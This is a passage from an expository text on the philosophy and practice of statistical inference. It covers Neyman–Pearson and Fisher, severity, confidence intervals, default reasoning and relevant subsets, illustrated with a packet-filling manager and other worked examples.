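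Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied to Fisher's objection that nobody can calculate errors of the second kind from the null hypothesis alone. Neyman agreed, and said that this was why a test needs stated alternatives. Fisher had also called it a well-known fallacy to conclude from a test that the null hypothesis is true. Neyman answered that Fisher had committed this fallacy himself in 1930, when he and a colleague treated a non-significant interaction between two fertilisers as absent.

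In practice, Fisher and Neyman were closer than their theories suggest. Fisher wrote in his textbook that once a deviation is clearly significant, it makes no practical difference whether the p-value is 0.01 or 0.000001. Neyman saw that this amounts to following a rule with a fixed cut-off. Neyman, in turn, wrote of evidence in his papers on galaxies. The two still disagreed about whether a rejection is a reason to believe anything about the case at hand.

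Egon Pearson, who devised the theory with Neyman, sided with Fisher on this point. In a 1955 reply to Fisher, quoted by Mayo, Pearson said that he and Neyman had always shared Fisher's view of a statistical test as "a means of learning". He said they had never meant that a researcher should finally accept or reject a scientific hypothesis because of a statistical analysis. But he defended the use of explicit alternatives, and said that this "heresy" had been his own idea.

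### "Decide to" and "decide that"

Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, argued that people use the same mathematics for two purposes. A lamp manufacturer must decide whether to release a batch of lamps. He considers a batch good if 4% of the lamps are defective and bad if 10% are, and he releases it if a random sample of 25 lamps contains fewer than three defective ones. This rule withholds about 8% of good batches and releases about 54% of bad ones, so he would be wise to test more lamps. For him, "rejecting" a batch means keeping it off the market.

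Unlike the manufacturer, who decides *to* do something, a geneticist who tests whether two genes lie on the same chromosome decides *that* something is true or has strong support. She rejects the hypothesis that the genes are unlinked and publishes her result, but she does not release or withhold anything. According to Birnbaum, she and her colleagues take "reject" as a report that the evidence gives appreciable but limited support to linkage, and they know that later studies might reverse her judgement.

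Birnbaum thought the word "reject" alone was inadequate for the geneticist, because the strength of the evidence depends on the error rates. He wrote such results in the form (reject *H*₁ for *H*₂, α, β), where α is the significance level and β is the probability of a Type II error. He regarded (reject *H*₁ for *H*₂, 0.06, 0.08) as strong evidence for *H*₂. Error rates of 0.5 and 0.5 make the evidence worthless, because a coin toss has the same error rates.

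The two outcomes of a test can also differ in strength as evidence. If α is 0 and β is 0.2, a rejection is conclusive because it never happens when *H*₁ is true, but a failure to reject is only weak evidence for *H*₁ because it happens a fifth of the time when *H*₂ is true.

In this notation, the manager's result is (reject 500 g for 505 g, 0.05, 0.20). It commits her to a claim about the evidence from this machine, and she can make that claim whether or not she resets the machine. Birnbaum, following the statistician John Tukey, added that before drawing a scientific conclusion from strong statistical evidence, a researcher also has to judge whether the model is adequate and whether the conclusion is compatible with what else she knows. If the manager knew that the scales had been reading high that morning, she could report the same result and still refuse to conclude that the machine was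 overfilling.

Birnbaum gave no formula for turning the two error rates into a degree of strength. He set only a minimum requirement, that a method should seldom find strong evidence for *H*₂ when *H*₁ is true and should find it much more often when *H*₂ is true. He called this the confidence concept. His notation also omits the observed average, so averages of 503.3 g and 510 g still lead to the same report.

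### Severity

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) proposed calculating a separate error probability for each claim after seeing the data. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. Their informal example is a student who scores very high on a difficult exam. Someone who considers only long-run error rates would conclude that she has mastered the material because people who always draw this conclusion from such a score are rarely wrong. Mayo and Spanos would conclude this because a student who had not mastered the material would almost certainly have scored lower.

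For the packets, consider the claim that the mean is above 501 g. The claim is false if the mean is 501 g or less. A mean of exactly 501 g is the hardest of these cases to rule out, so we calculate how often the average would then be below the observed 504 g. The standard error is 2 g, so 504 g is 1.5 standard errors above 501 g:

$$\text{SEV}(\text{mean} > 501) = P(\bar{x} < 504 \text{ if the mean is } 501) = P(Z < 1.5) \approx 0.93$$

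Here *Z* is a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean were 501 g, the average would fall below the observed 504 g 93% of the time, so the data are fairly good evidence that the mean is above 501 g. For the claim that the mean is above 503 g, the severity is only 0.69. With a mean of 503 g, an average of 504 g or more would occur 31% of the time, so the observed average is poor evidence that the mean is above 503 g.

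The severity also depends on the average she observes, even though her verdict is "reject" in every column of this table:

| Claim | Average 503.3 g | Average 504 g | Average 510 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 500 g | 0.95 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| The mean is above 501 g | 0.87 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| The mean is above 503 g | 0.56 | 0.69 | over 0.99 |
| The mean is above 505 g | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

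Rejecting 500 g does not entitle the manager to say that the machine overfills by 5 g or more, even though she chose 505 g as her alternative. As the bottom row shows, the severity of that claim is only 0.31 when the average is 504 g. When the average only just reaches the cut-off, the severity of a claim that the mean is above some value equals 1 minus the power against that value. For 505 g, that is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Higher power against 505 g therefore makes a bare rejection weaker evidence that the mean is above 505 g.

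Severity also helps with very large samples, which can make a trivial difference significant. If the manager weighed 2,500 packets, the standard error would be 0.2 g, and an average of 500.4 g would give the same p-value, 0.023, that she found with 25 packets. But the severity of the claim that the mean is above 501 g would fall from 0.93 to about 0.001. When a test does not reject, as in Mayo's water plant example, the same calculation indicates how large a departure the data rule out.

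#### Objections to severity

A severity of 0.93 does not mean that the claim has a 0.93 probability of being true. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein object that severity can conflict with other ways of judging hypotheses after seeing the data, including posterior probabilities. For example, suppose 1 machine in 100 overfills by exactly 5 g and the other 99 work properly. An average of 504 g is about 6.5 times as probable from the overfilling machine as from a working one. The odds that a machine with this average is overfilling are therefore about 6.5 to 99, a probability of about 6%. The claim that its mean is above 501 g is then probably false, even though it has a severity of 0.93.

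Mayo and Spanos reply that a criterion that conflicts with severity is a different criterion that serves the goals of error statistics less well. This is unlikely to satisfy a manager who knows the 1% figure, since most of the machines she stops will be working properly. Neyman and Pearson would have let her use that figure. Mayo reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's remark that the pair devised methods without prior probabilities because they found legitimate ones so rarely available. Severity is most useful in the common case where no legitimate prior is available.

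Mayo and Spanos also acknowledge that a claim and its denial can both fail to reach high severity. At 504 g, the severity is 0.69 for a mean above 503 g and 0.31 for a mean of at most 503 g, so the manager should assert neither. Mayo and Spanos left the full logic of severity to future work and did not set a severity level at which a person may assert a claim, so the manager still has to decide whether 0.93 is enough.

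### Whether to accept statements at all

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that inductive reasoning should yield only probabilities. As Kyburg describes his position, when people talk as though they infer conclusions outright, they are abbreviating an argument that gives each conclusion a probability. On this view, the manager should calculate the probability that the machine is overfilling, use it to weigh the costs of resetting and not resetting, and choose the better action without asserting anything about the mean.

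Kyburg agreed that we need probabilities to make decisions, but he thought we must also accept some statements as evidence from which to calculate those probabilities. Suppose two friends planning a picnic have a theory that gives the probability of rain for any atmospheric pressure. They need the actual pressure to apply the theory, and their barometer reading may be slightly wrong. They must therefore infer the pressure from the reading and accept it before they can calculate the probability of rain. The manager does the same when she takes the numbers on her scales as the weights of the packets.

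There is a way around this, as Kyburg recognised. The friends can include the barometer's errors in the calculation. Suppose the reading makes it 98% probable that the pressure is low, and that the probability of rain is 0.80 if it is low and 0.30 if it is not. The probability of rain given the reading is then

$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.79$$

This is almost the 0.80 they would have found by accepting that the pressure is low. Kyburg conceded that the method works for any single premise, if the friends can reasonably combine what they know about the barometer with what they know about the weather. The method can fail when an argument uses several accepted premises together.

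The barometer example therefore does not settle the matter, but Kyburg had other replies to Carnap. He argued that acceptance is useful even if it is only an approximation. People do accept well-supported conclusions, and he thought we should not dismiss a habit that has developed over many thousands of years and mostly works. Doing without acceptance would also be enormously laborious, because an engineer would have to restate every argument about quantities as an argument about what someone saw on an instrument. These are good reasons for a busy person to accept statements, but Carnap could grant them all and still regard acceptance as a shortcut.

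Kyburg's more serious reply is that even after the friends have allowed for the barometer's errors, they still take it for granted that the needle pointed to a certain number. If they accept nothing that they might later withdraw, this observation has to be beyond correction, but people misread dials. Kyburg doubted that any statement with real content is beyond correction. He thought it more reasonable to use evidence that we regard as practically certain, which means accepting statements that we may have to give up.

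A defender of Carnap could answer that evidence doesn't have to be certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating probabilities when an observation makes a statement more probable without making it certain. The friends could then say that a glance at the dial made it 99% probable that the needle pointed to 990, but they would need some basis for the 99%.

Kyburg raised the same difficulty about the probabilities at the start of a calculation. The doctor in the virus example assumed that 60% of the patients in the pool were carriers. If that figure is only her opinion, a colleague with a different opinion can reason the same way to a different answer, and the argument gives them no way to agree. Some theorists would derive the starting probabilities from a general principle, such as treating all possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any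 of them. Kyburg thought this too dictatorial, and preferred figures that scientists have established from public data. To establish the doctor's figure, someone has to examine a sample of patients and conclude that about 60% of the pool are carriers, and that conclusion is itself a verdict. The manager's figure of 10 g for the standard deviation of the packets is another, since she accepted it because of long experience with the machine.

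## Building a confidence interval

A verdict such as "about 60% of the pool are carriers" locates an unknown quantity rather than just rejecting one value for it. A confidence interval replaces "about" with two limits. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, noticed that practical statisticians were already close to this idea. They rarely published an estimate without a margin of error, as in 504 ± 2, and they took the true value to lie within some multiple of that margin. Neyman wanted to say exactly what such a statement guarantees.

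### The demand that Neyman dropped

Ideally, given the data, the unknown quantity would have a high probability of lying between the two limits. Neyman considered this requirement and gave it up. The quantity is usually a constant, so on the frequency reading it either lies between the limits or does not, just as the hypothesis about the tea-taster is either true or false. Neyman did not know the 1,000th decimal of π, but it is one particular digit. Similarly, the average income of Londoners in 1935 either lay between £100 and £300 or did not.

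Bayes's theorem would give the probability if the quantity came from a random process with known frequencies, like the pool in which 60% of patients carry a virus. Neyman called this solution theoretically perfect but thought such cases were rare. He accepted that a person could calculate a probability for the London income from earlier economic knowledge under Harold Jeffreys's theory of probability, which differed from his own but which he considered just as legitimate.

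The limits, unlike the quantity, do vary. Before the manager weighs her 25 packets, their average could take many values, and so could any limits she computes from it. Neyman therefore asked for a rule that turns data into a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* such that

$$P(L \le \theta \le U) = 0.95 \quad \text{whatever the true value } \theta \text{ may be}$$

This probability is the rule's coverage. It has to be the same for every θ, because the manager does not know the true value. If a rule had 95% coverage for a mean of 500 g but only 60% for a mean of 505 g, she could not tell how often her statements would be correct.

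### Three steps and a long run

With such a rule, the statistician observes the data, computes the two limits, and states that the true value lies between them. Neyman treated these three steps as one random experiment that has a 0.95 probability of ending in a true statement. If the statistician always works this way, about 95% of her statements will be true.

As with significance levels, the problems can be quite different from one another. Each has the same probability of ending in a correct statement, which is enough to determine the long-run frequency of correct statements.

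Now suppose she draws a sample and gets limits of 1 and 2. Neyman argued that the true value is a constant, so the probability that it lies between 1 and 2 is either 1 or 0, not 0.95. She doesn't know which of the two it is.

Fisher objected in 1955 that it was illogical to accept a general formula and then reject the result of putting numbers into it. Neyman replied with the example of a fair coin tossed twice, where the probability of exactly one head is 1/2. If both tosses land heads, putting the observed number into the formula gives "the probability that 2 equals 1 is 1/2", which is nonsense because the formula was about a number that could still vary.

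Neyman also compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance. Gamblers may bet however they like, but the rules give the bank the same probability of winning against every bet. The gambler's choice corresponds to the unknown value, and a win for the bank corresponds to a correct statement. The bank knows roughly how many games it will win. When the roulette ball has stopped at sector 1, however, that result does not help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet. (Several statisticians have since tried to attach a probability to limits already computed.)

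### Collecting the values that a test would not reject

Neyman found his rules by way of tests. Take any possible mean *m* for the packets. The standard error is 2 g, so if *m* is the true mean, the average of 25 packets falls within 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 g of it 95% of the time. A test at level 0.05 can therefore reject *m* whenever the average is more than 3.92 g away. Neyman called the remaining samples the region of acceptance for *m*. The manager's average was 504 g:

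| Mean under test | Averages that do not lead to rejection | Verdict at 504 g |
|---|---|---|
| 499 g | 495.08 to 502.92 g | Reject |
| 500 g | 496.08 to 503.92 g | Reject |
| 501 g | 497.08 to 504.92 g | Do not reject |
| 507 g | 503.08 to 510.92 g | Do not reject |
| 508 g | 504.08 to 511.92 g | Reject |

If she tests every possible mean this way and collects those she does not reject, she gets the interval 504 ± 3.92 g, or 500.08 g to 507.92 g.

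The average is within 3.92 g of *m* exactly when *m* is within 3.92 g of the average, so the interval misses the true mean only when the test of the true mean wrongly rejects it, which happens 5% of the time. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes the same construction using p-values, where the interval keeps every value whose p-value is at least 0.05. Conversely, if she has any rule for calculating limits with 95% coverage, she can reject the values outside the limits and have a test at level 0.05.

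An interval thus joins infinitely many rejections with "and". Joining two conclusions raised the Frisbee team's risk of a false conclusion, but the manager's risk does not rise. All her hypotheses concern the same mean, so only one can be true and at most one of her rejections can be false, which happens 5% of the time. Limits for several quantities at once need a separate treatment.

The interval has to match the test. The manager's original test looked only for overfilling and had a cut-off of 503.29 g, while the interval comes from tests that reject in both directions. At an average of 503.5 g, her original test would reject 500 g, but the interval would run from 499.58 g to 507.42 g and include it. At an average of 504 g, the means her original test would not reject are all those above 504 − 3.29 = 500.71 g, with no upper limit. Neyman called this one-sided estimation and recommended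 it for people who need only one limit, such as a buyer who wants to know the highest percentage of defective items a batch might contain.

### What the interval adds to a verdict

The manager cannot tell from the rejection of 500 g how far the mean is from 500 g. The samples of 25 and 2,500 packets both gave a p-value of 0.023, but the interval is 500.08 to 507.92 g for the smaller sample and 500.01 to 500.79 g for the larger.

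The interval is just as useful when the test does not reject the null hypothesis. An average of 502 g gives an interval of 498.08 to 505.92 g, which includes both the manager's 500 g and the auditor's 505 g, so neither would be tempted to conclude that their own null hypothesis is true.

An interval can also support the conclusion that the true value lies within a given range. *Confirming the Null* (2024), a paper on tests of equivalence, counts a hypothesis as confirmed when the whole interval lies inside the hypothesized range, and as undecided when only part of it does. Suppose the manager accepts any mean between 499 g and 501 g. The interval from 500.08 g to 507.92 g does not settle whether the mean is acceptable. If she weighed 1,083 packets and they averaged 500.2 g, the interval would run from 499.6 g to 500.8 g, and she could conclude that the machine is working acceptably.

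Her conclusion is still categorical, because she states that the mean lies between the two limits. Neyman wrote in 1977 that the user should "assert (or act on the assumption)" that the value lies within the limits, which allows the verdict to be read as an assertion or as a basis for action. The interval does not rank the values inside it, so 500.1 g and 504 g have equal status, as values the test did not reject.

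### Different rules with the same coverage

The 95% is a property of the rule, and several rules can have the same coverage. In Neyman's example, a process produces two numbers at random between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. One rule is to conclude that θ is between 4/3 and 4 times the average of the two numbers. Another is to conclude that θ is between the larger number and twice the larger number. Both rules have 75% coverage.

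If the numbers are 0.1 and 1.9, the rule based on the average gives 1.33 to 4, and the rule based on the larger number gives 1.9 to 3.8. Neyman answered that the two rules are equally reliable, because each produces a true statement three times in four, but that the theory gives no reason to judge the two numerical intervals either equally or unequally reliable. In this case we can see a difference without the theory, because the process has already produced 1.9, so its maximum cannot be lower and the first interval's values below 1.9 are impossible.

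Neyman preferred the rule based on the larger number because its intervals are always less than three-quarters as long as the other rule's. In 1977 he compared the rules again, using samples of ten numbers and 90% coverage. In 100 simulated experiments, both rules' intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, but those based on the largest number were much shorter. For a true maximum of 100, typical intervals would be about 91 to 115 with that rule and 77 to 143 with the rule based on the average.

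Neyman also warned that two statisticians with the same data and equally valid rules could report "between 1 and 3" and "between 4 and 5", in which case at least one of them must be wrong. He advised their client to learn about the long-run properties of the two rules and then choose between them.

### Intervals without limits

The values that a test does not reject do not always form an ordinary interval. The standard example is the ratio of two means, known as Fieller's problem. Suppose researchers want to know how many times as effective a new painkiller is as a standard one. They estimate each drug's average effect on a pain scale, with independent errors and a standard error of 1 point for each estimate.

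Let *x* be the estimated effect of the standard drug and *y* that of the new one. If the true ratio is ρ, then *y* − ρ*x* is zero on average, and its standard error is √(1 + ρ²). The researchers keep every ρ for which

$$|y - \rho x| \le 1.96\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$$

Solving this for three possible results gives three kinds of answer:

| Standard drug (*x*) | New drug (*y*) | Ratios that the test does not reject |
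|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.86 to 3.09 |
| 1 | 6 | Below −6.08 or above 1.86 |
| 1 | 1 | Every number |

When *x* is 1, the interval for the standard drug's effect runs from −0.96 to 2.96. The effect could be slightly above or below zero, and dividing by such a number can give a very large positive or negative ratio. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the ratio's confidence limits are finite only if the interval for the denominator excludes zero.

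Even the two-piece answer is informative. The researchers can assert that the ratio is not between −6.08 and 1.86, so the new drug's effect, in whichever direction, is at least 1.86 times as large as the standard drug's. Evans, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction*, see nothing illogical in a two-piece region. For example, if a mean lies between −0.96 and 2.96, its reciprocal must be below −1.04 or above 0.34.

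They do call the answer "every number" absurd, because a region should indicate how accurate an estimate is and this one does not. Their alternative keeps the values that the data make more probable than before, so it needs a prior.

Someone without a prior cannot require finite limits and still guarantee the stated coverage. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that Fieller's method has exactly the stated coverage for normally distributed data, and report earlier proofs that the coverage of any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level. For example, if the new drug's true effect is 6 and the standard drug's is 0.001, the ratio is 6,000. If the standard drug's effect were 0.0001, the ratio would be 60,000, but the data would look practically the same. A method that always gives finite limits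 would give much the same limits in both cases, and a sufficiently large ratio would almost always lie outside them.

When the answer is "every number", the researchers can assert nothing about the ratio, and they should report that. Franz points out that if they publish only the finite intervals, the coverage of those intervals can be arbitrarily low. Suppose that both drugs have almost no effect. The method then gives "every number" about 85% of the time, and that answer is never wrong. The errors, 5% of all answers, fall among the other 15%, so about a third of those are false.

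### Intervals with nothing in them

A test can also reject every value. Neyman found this in his example with two random numbers. Suppose the test rejects θ unless both numbers lie between 0.134θ and θ. Both do 75% of the time when θ is the true maximum. If the numbers are 0.1 and 1.9, an unrejected θ would have to be at least 1.9 and at most 0.75, so the test rejects every value. Neyman ruled out such tests for building intervals by requiring that at least one value go unrejected for every possible sample.

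Empty intervals occur in practice. Lee, Jo and Lee (2021), in *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in South Korea*, analysed three national surveys from 2020 in which 0 of 1,500, 1 of 1,440 and 3 of 1,379 blood samples tested positive. In an earlier evaluation of this type of antibody test, 1 of 35 samples without antibodies tested positive. If that false-positive rate is exactly right, 1,500 samples should produce about 43 positives even if nobody in the country has antibodies. The statistical test rejects a prevalence of zero if there are fewer than 31 positives, and higher prevalences fit worse. All three surveys gave an empty 95% interval.

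The prevalence cannot lie in an empty interval, so Lee and colleagues concluded that the assumed accuracy of the antibody test was doubtful. That is reasonable, since one false positive in 35 samples is also compatible with a much lower false-positive rate. If 31 of the 1,500 samples had tested positive, the interval would have run from 0 to about 0.07%. It would have looked very precise, but the model would still have fit the data poorly.

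But an empty interval is not always strong evidence against the model. In Neyman's example, the rejected rule produces an empty interval about 13% of the time even when the model is correct. In the first Korean survey, by contrast, the probability of no positives would have been less than one in a billion billion if the assumed accuracy had been right.

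## Withholding or withdrawing a verdict

In the Korean surveys, the empty interval was a sign that something was wrong. Usually the result looks ordinary, and the reason to give it up comes from somewhere else. Wheeler and Pereira (2004), in *Epistemology and artificial intelligence*, describe a random sample of high school students whose average height seems a good estimate of the average for the whole school. If the researcher then learns that every student in the sample plays on the varsity basketball team, she no longer has good reason to believe her conclusion, even though her measurements are still accurate, she did draw the names at random, and the new information doesn't contradict anything she knew.

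She has to withdraw her verdict if she learns about the basketball team after reaching it, and she should withhold it if she learns beforehand, although the measurements are the same.

### Verdicts as default conclusions

Computer scientists have a notation for reasoning of this kind. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for conclusions that people draw by default and may later have to modify or reject. A default rule has a prerequisite α, one or more conditions β, and a conclusion γ:

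$$\frac{\alpha : \beta_1, \ldots, \beta_n}{\gamma}$$

Someone who knows α may conclude γ, unless she knows that one of the conditions is false. In the usual example, someone who knows that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, unless she knows that Tweety is a penguin. She may conclude this without knowing that Tweety is not a penguin, as long as she has no information that it is.

In *Statistical Defaults and Paraconsistency*, Wheeler (2002) credits Kyburg and Teng with being the first to write classical statistical inferences as default rules, in the late 1990s. The prerequisite of such a rule is the sample, for example 25 packets with an average weight of 504 g, and the conclusion is the verdict. The rule applies only if the researcher has no reason to think the sample misleading. This matches what researchers do. They cannot check directly that a sample resembles the population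 without already knowing the population, so they look for signs of bias and go ahead if they find none.

Wheeler and Pereira write the confidence interval for the students' average height as a conclusion with a prerequisite and further conditions. The prerequisite is that the sample's average is 195 cm and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. One condition is that the tape measure is accurate. People rarely check a new tape measure, and trust the manufacturer until the results look strange. If the researcher discovers that the tape is faulty, she still read 195 cm from it, but she can no longer use that reading to estimate the school's average. Another condition is that she has no other measurements. If she takes a second sample, she should replace the interval with a narrower one that uses both.

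Even if every condition holds, 5% of samples lead to a false conclusion. Wheeler and Pereira regard such a conclusion as warranted but false, and the stated error rate allows for it. If the tape is faulty, however, the 5% no longer describes the researcher's risk of error.

### The three conditions of the tea experiment

Reiter's rules have no place for an error rate, so a rule with many checks for bias looks no better than a rule with none. Wheeler therefore attached an error bound ε to each rule. The bound states that the conclusion will be false at most a fraction ε of the time over long-run use of the rule. He called a rule sound if this statement is true, and good if the bound is also small, typically below 0.05. (When a conclusion depends on several rules, Wheeler adds up their bounds.)

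He applied this to the tea experiment. The prerequisite is that the student identified the order correctly for all five cups, the conclusion is that she can taste the difference, and the error bound is 1/32. There are three conditions:

- The sample is unbiased.
- The five cups are the largest appropriate sample available.
- No known prior probabilities lead to a conflicting result.

The condition about bias fails if the cups with milk first are visibly paler. A student with no special sense of taste could then name all five correctly almost every time. A student who only guesses still has a 1/32 chance of five right answers, but the researcher's risk of wrongly crediting a student with the talent is much higher. The researcher should also withdraw her conclusion if she learns that nobody stirred the tea. The student may still have the talent, but the researcher can no longer infer it from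 this test.

Now suppose the student tasted ten cups, and she got the first five right but only two of the other five. A guessing student gets at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, so the full sample does not justify rejecting the hypothesis that she is guessing. The researcher's statement about the first five cups is true, but the researcher may not use those results alone when all ten are available.

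The condition about prior probabilities fails if the researcher knows how rare the talent is. If only one student in a hundred has it, most students who pass the test will have been guessing.

Under these rules, a false condition blocks the conclusion only if the researcher knows that it is false, so a careless researcher who never looks at the colour of the tea can still draw the conclusion. Wheeler addresses this problem with the error bound. Whether the rule is sound depends on how often it leads to false conclusions, and so on how thoroughly she checks for bias. She may follow the rule correctly and still state a false error rate.

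### Random samples that mislead

Textbooks recommend random sampling as protection against bias. Wheeler reports that Kyburg and Teng claimed a random draw is not enough to make a sample representative, and he agrees. In his example, someone wants to know what proportion of the shelled walnuts in a barrel are broken. She draws a sample at random, but all of it happens to come from the bottom of the barrel. Broken pieces settle there, so she knows that her sample contains too many of them, even though she drew it properly.

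If she draws 50 walnuts at random, it is almost impossible for all of them to come from the bottom, but milder imbalances are common enough to matter. About 3% of the time, at least 32 of the 50 will come from the lower half. Suppose 32 do, and 16 of them are broken, along with 2 of the 18 from the upper half. Her estimate from the whole sample would be that 36% of the walnuts in the barrel are broken. If she estimates the two halves separately and averages the results, she gets about 31%. She can do this only if she recorded the depth of each walnut, but she can then correct the conclusion instead of giving it up.

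She cannot react to every fact in this way, because every sample is unusual in some respect. Kyburg and Teng, in *Evaluating Defaults*, offer a test for which facts matter. Suppose we know that between 85% and 95% of birds fly, and are willing to conclude that a particular bird flies. We then learn that it is red. If we have seen few red birds and know only that between 50% and 100% of them fly, the conclusion stands, because this range is less precise than the general one but does not conflict with it. If we know that between 50% and 90% of red birds fly, the ranges conflict, because neither contains the other, and we should withdraw the conclusion. The colour matters only if we know something about how it affects the frequency.

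Kyburg and Teng also require a rule to be reliable in every situation where it applies, not just on average. They count a default rule as valid at a given error tolerance only if its conclusion is false in at most that proportion of relevant cases, whatever further evidence the person may have. The intervals in the previous section had to meet only a weaker standard, since their coverage is an average over all the samples the researcher might draw.

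### Two instruments

The difference can be large even if nobody made a mistake. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) imagined a researcher who takes one measurement from whichever of two populations a random device chooses. Both populations have the same unknown mean, but one has a much larger spread, and the researcher knows which one the device chose. Statisticians usually retell this example with two weighing machines.

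Suppose a fair coin chooses between a precise instrument with a standard deviation of 1 and an imprecise one with a standard deviation of 10. The researcher always reports her reading ± 16.45. With the imprecise instrument, this interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side and contains the true value 90% of the time. With the precise instrument, it contains the true value practically every time. The average is 95%, so the rule satisfies Neyman's definition of a 95% confidence interval.

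But the researcher knows which instrument she used. If it was the imprecise one, she knows that intervals like hers are wrong 10% of the time. If it was the precise one, her interval is about eight times as wide as 95% coverage requires. She could instead report ± 19.6 with the imprecise instrument and ± 1.96 with the precise one, which would give 95% coverage with each instrument and therefore overall.

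Mayo (2017), in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example*, gives a simpler version. If one scale is always right and another is right half the time, and you use each half the time, you are right three times in four. But if you know you have just used the worse scale, the three-in-four figure is hardly relevant to this reading.

#### The case for the overall rate

Cox's own example was a test, and it includes the best argument for ignoring which instrument was used. The null hypothesis is that the mean is 0, and the alternative is that it is 10. Rejecting the null when the reading is above 1.645 on the precise instrument, or above 16.45 on the imprecise one, keeps the false rejection rate at 5% for each instrument. Cox called this the conditional test.

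The Neyman-Pearson lemma leads to a different test. The precise instrument can separate 0 from 10 almost perfectly, so the researcher can use a cut-off of 5 for it and make almost no false rejections. This leaves nearly all of her permitted false rejections for the imprecise instrument, where she can use a cut-off of about 12.8 and have a false rejection rate of 10%.

| | Conditional test | Test with the greatest overall power |
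|---|---|---|
| False rejections, precise instrument | 5% | almost 0% |
| False rejections, imprecise instrument | 5% | 10% |
| False rejections overall | 5% | 5% |
| Power overall | 63% | 69% |

Someone who cares only about the long run should prefer the test in the right-hand column. Cox accepted this for a person who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, although he doubted that anyone would sensibly specify these. But he thought the test was "surely no good" for a person who wants to know what she can learn from her own data. It lets her call a reading from the imprecise instrument more significant because she might have used the other instrument, even though she knows she didn't.

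### Two bubbles

With the two instruments, the researcher knows before she takes the reading that her interval will be better or worse than average. In other cases she can learn this only from the data. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate this with an old example about a lost submersible, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers on the surface want to locate the hatch.

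One rule is to state that the hatch lies between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the bubbles are on opposite sides half the time, and the rule has 50% coverage. But if the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, they must have come from opposite halves of the vessel, so the hatch is certainly between them.

To find the coverage for bubbles that are closer together, measure in vessel lengths, so that each bubble comes from a uniform distribution of width 1 centred on the hatch. Call the distance between the bubbles *d*. The rear bubble can then be anywhere in a stretch of length 1 − *d*, since the front bubble also has to fit on the vessel. The hatch lies between the bubbles if the rear bubble is less than *d* behind it. For *d* up to 0.5, the coverage is therefore

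$$P(\text{hatch between the bubbles} \mid d) = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

If the bubbles are 0.1 apart, the coverage is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. The rescuers could allow for the distance by centring their interval on the midpoint between the bubbles and extending it by (1 − *d*)/4 in each direction. That interval has 50% coverage at every distance:

| Distance between bubbles | Coverage of the interval between them | Interval with 50% coverage at this distance |
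|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11% | midpoint ± 2.25 m |
| 2 m | 25% | midpoint ± 2 m |
| 5 m | 100% | midpoint ± 1.25 m |
| 9 m | 100% | midpoint ± 0.25 m |

Both rules have 50% coverage overall, and their intervals have the same average length, a third of the vessel, so the rescuers cannot choose between them on those grounds. But the adjusted interval is shortest when the rescuers know most about where the hatch is, while the interval between the bubbles is shortest when they know least. They would therefore be wrong to take a short interval between the bubbles as a sign of precision.

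Morey and colleagues give a more extreme example. A researcher takes two independent measurements from any continuous population. If the first is larger, she reports an interval containing every number, and otherwise she reports an empty one. This procedure has 50% coverage for the mean, yet she always knows whether her interval contains it.

### Which facts change the rate

Cox generally advised comparing the data with other possible data that match them in every feature that gives no information about the unknown quantity. The result of the coin toss that chose the instrument is one such feature, because its probabilities are the same whatever the true value is. The distance between the bubbles is another, because its distribution does not depend on where the submersible is. Statisticians call such a feature an ancillary statistic, and conditioning on it means calculating the error rate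 only among samples that have the same value of it.

Conditioning on everything would be useless, because among samples identical to the researcher's, the interval is either always right or always wrong, and she doesn't know which. Conditioning on a feature that depends on the unknown quantity raises a similar problem. Suppose the manager finds that her 25 packets average more than 510 g and wonders whether her 95% interval is still reliable. If the true mean is 500 g, every interval from such a high average misses it. If the true mean is 512 g, about 97% of them contain it. She doesn't know the true mean, so she has no new figure to replace 95%.

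The statistician R. J. Buehler studied this through a betting game in the 1950s. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) calls a subset of samples recognisable if the researcher can tell from her data that her sample is in it. Buehler's relevant subsets have to meet a stricter standard. A subset is relevant with a negative bias if coverage among its samples is below the stated level by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value. Samples with averages above 510 g form a recognisable subset but not a relevant one. Samples with bubbles less than 1 metre apart form a relevant one, since their coverage is never above about 11%.

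Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, show how ignoring a relevant subset can lose money. Two draws come from the whole numbers θ − 1, θ and θ + 1, each equally likely, and the interval runs from the smaller draw to the larger. The interval contains θ 7/9 of the time overall, but only 1/3 of the time when the draws are equal and always when they differ. If the draws are 3 and 5, for example, θ must be 4. Someone who relies on the 78% coverage and charges $0.78 for a bet that pays $1 if this interval contains θ will lose money to anyone who notices that the draws differ, buys the bet and resells it for nearly $1.

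Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, no relevant subsets remain if the researcher's confidence uses all the information in the data. When the standard deviation is known, the average weight of the packets contains all the information about the mean, so such a bettor has no advantage over the manager. The bettor does have an advantage over the rescuers, because the interval between the bubbles ignores the information in the distance between them.

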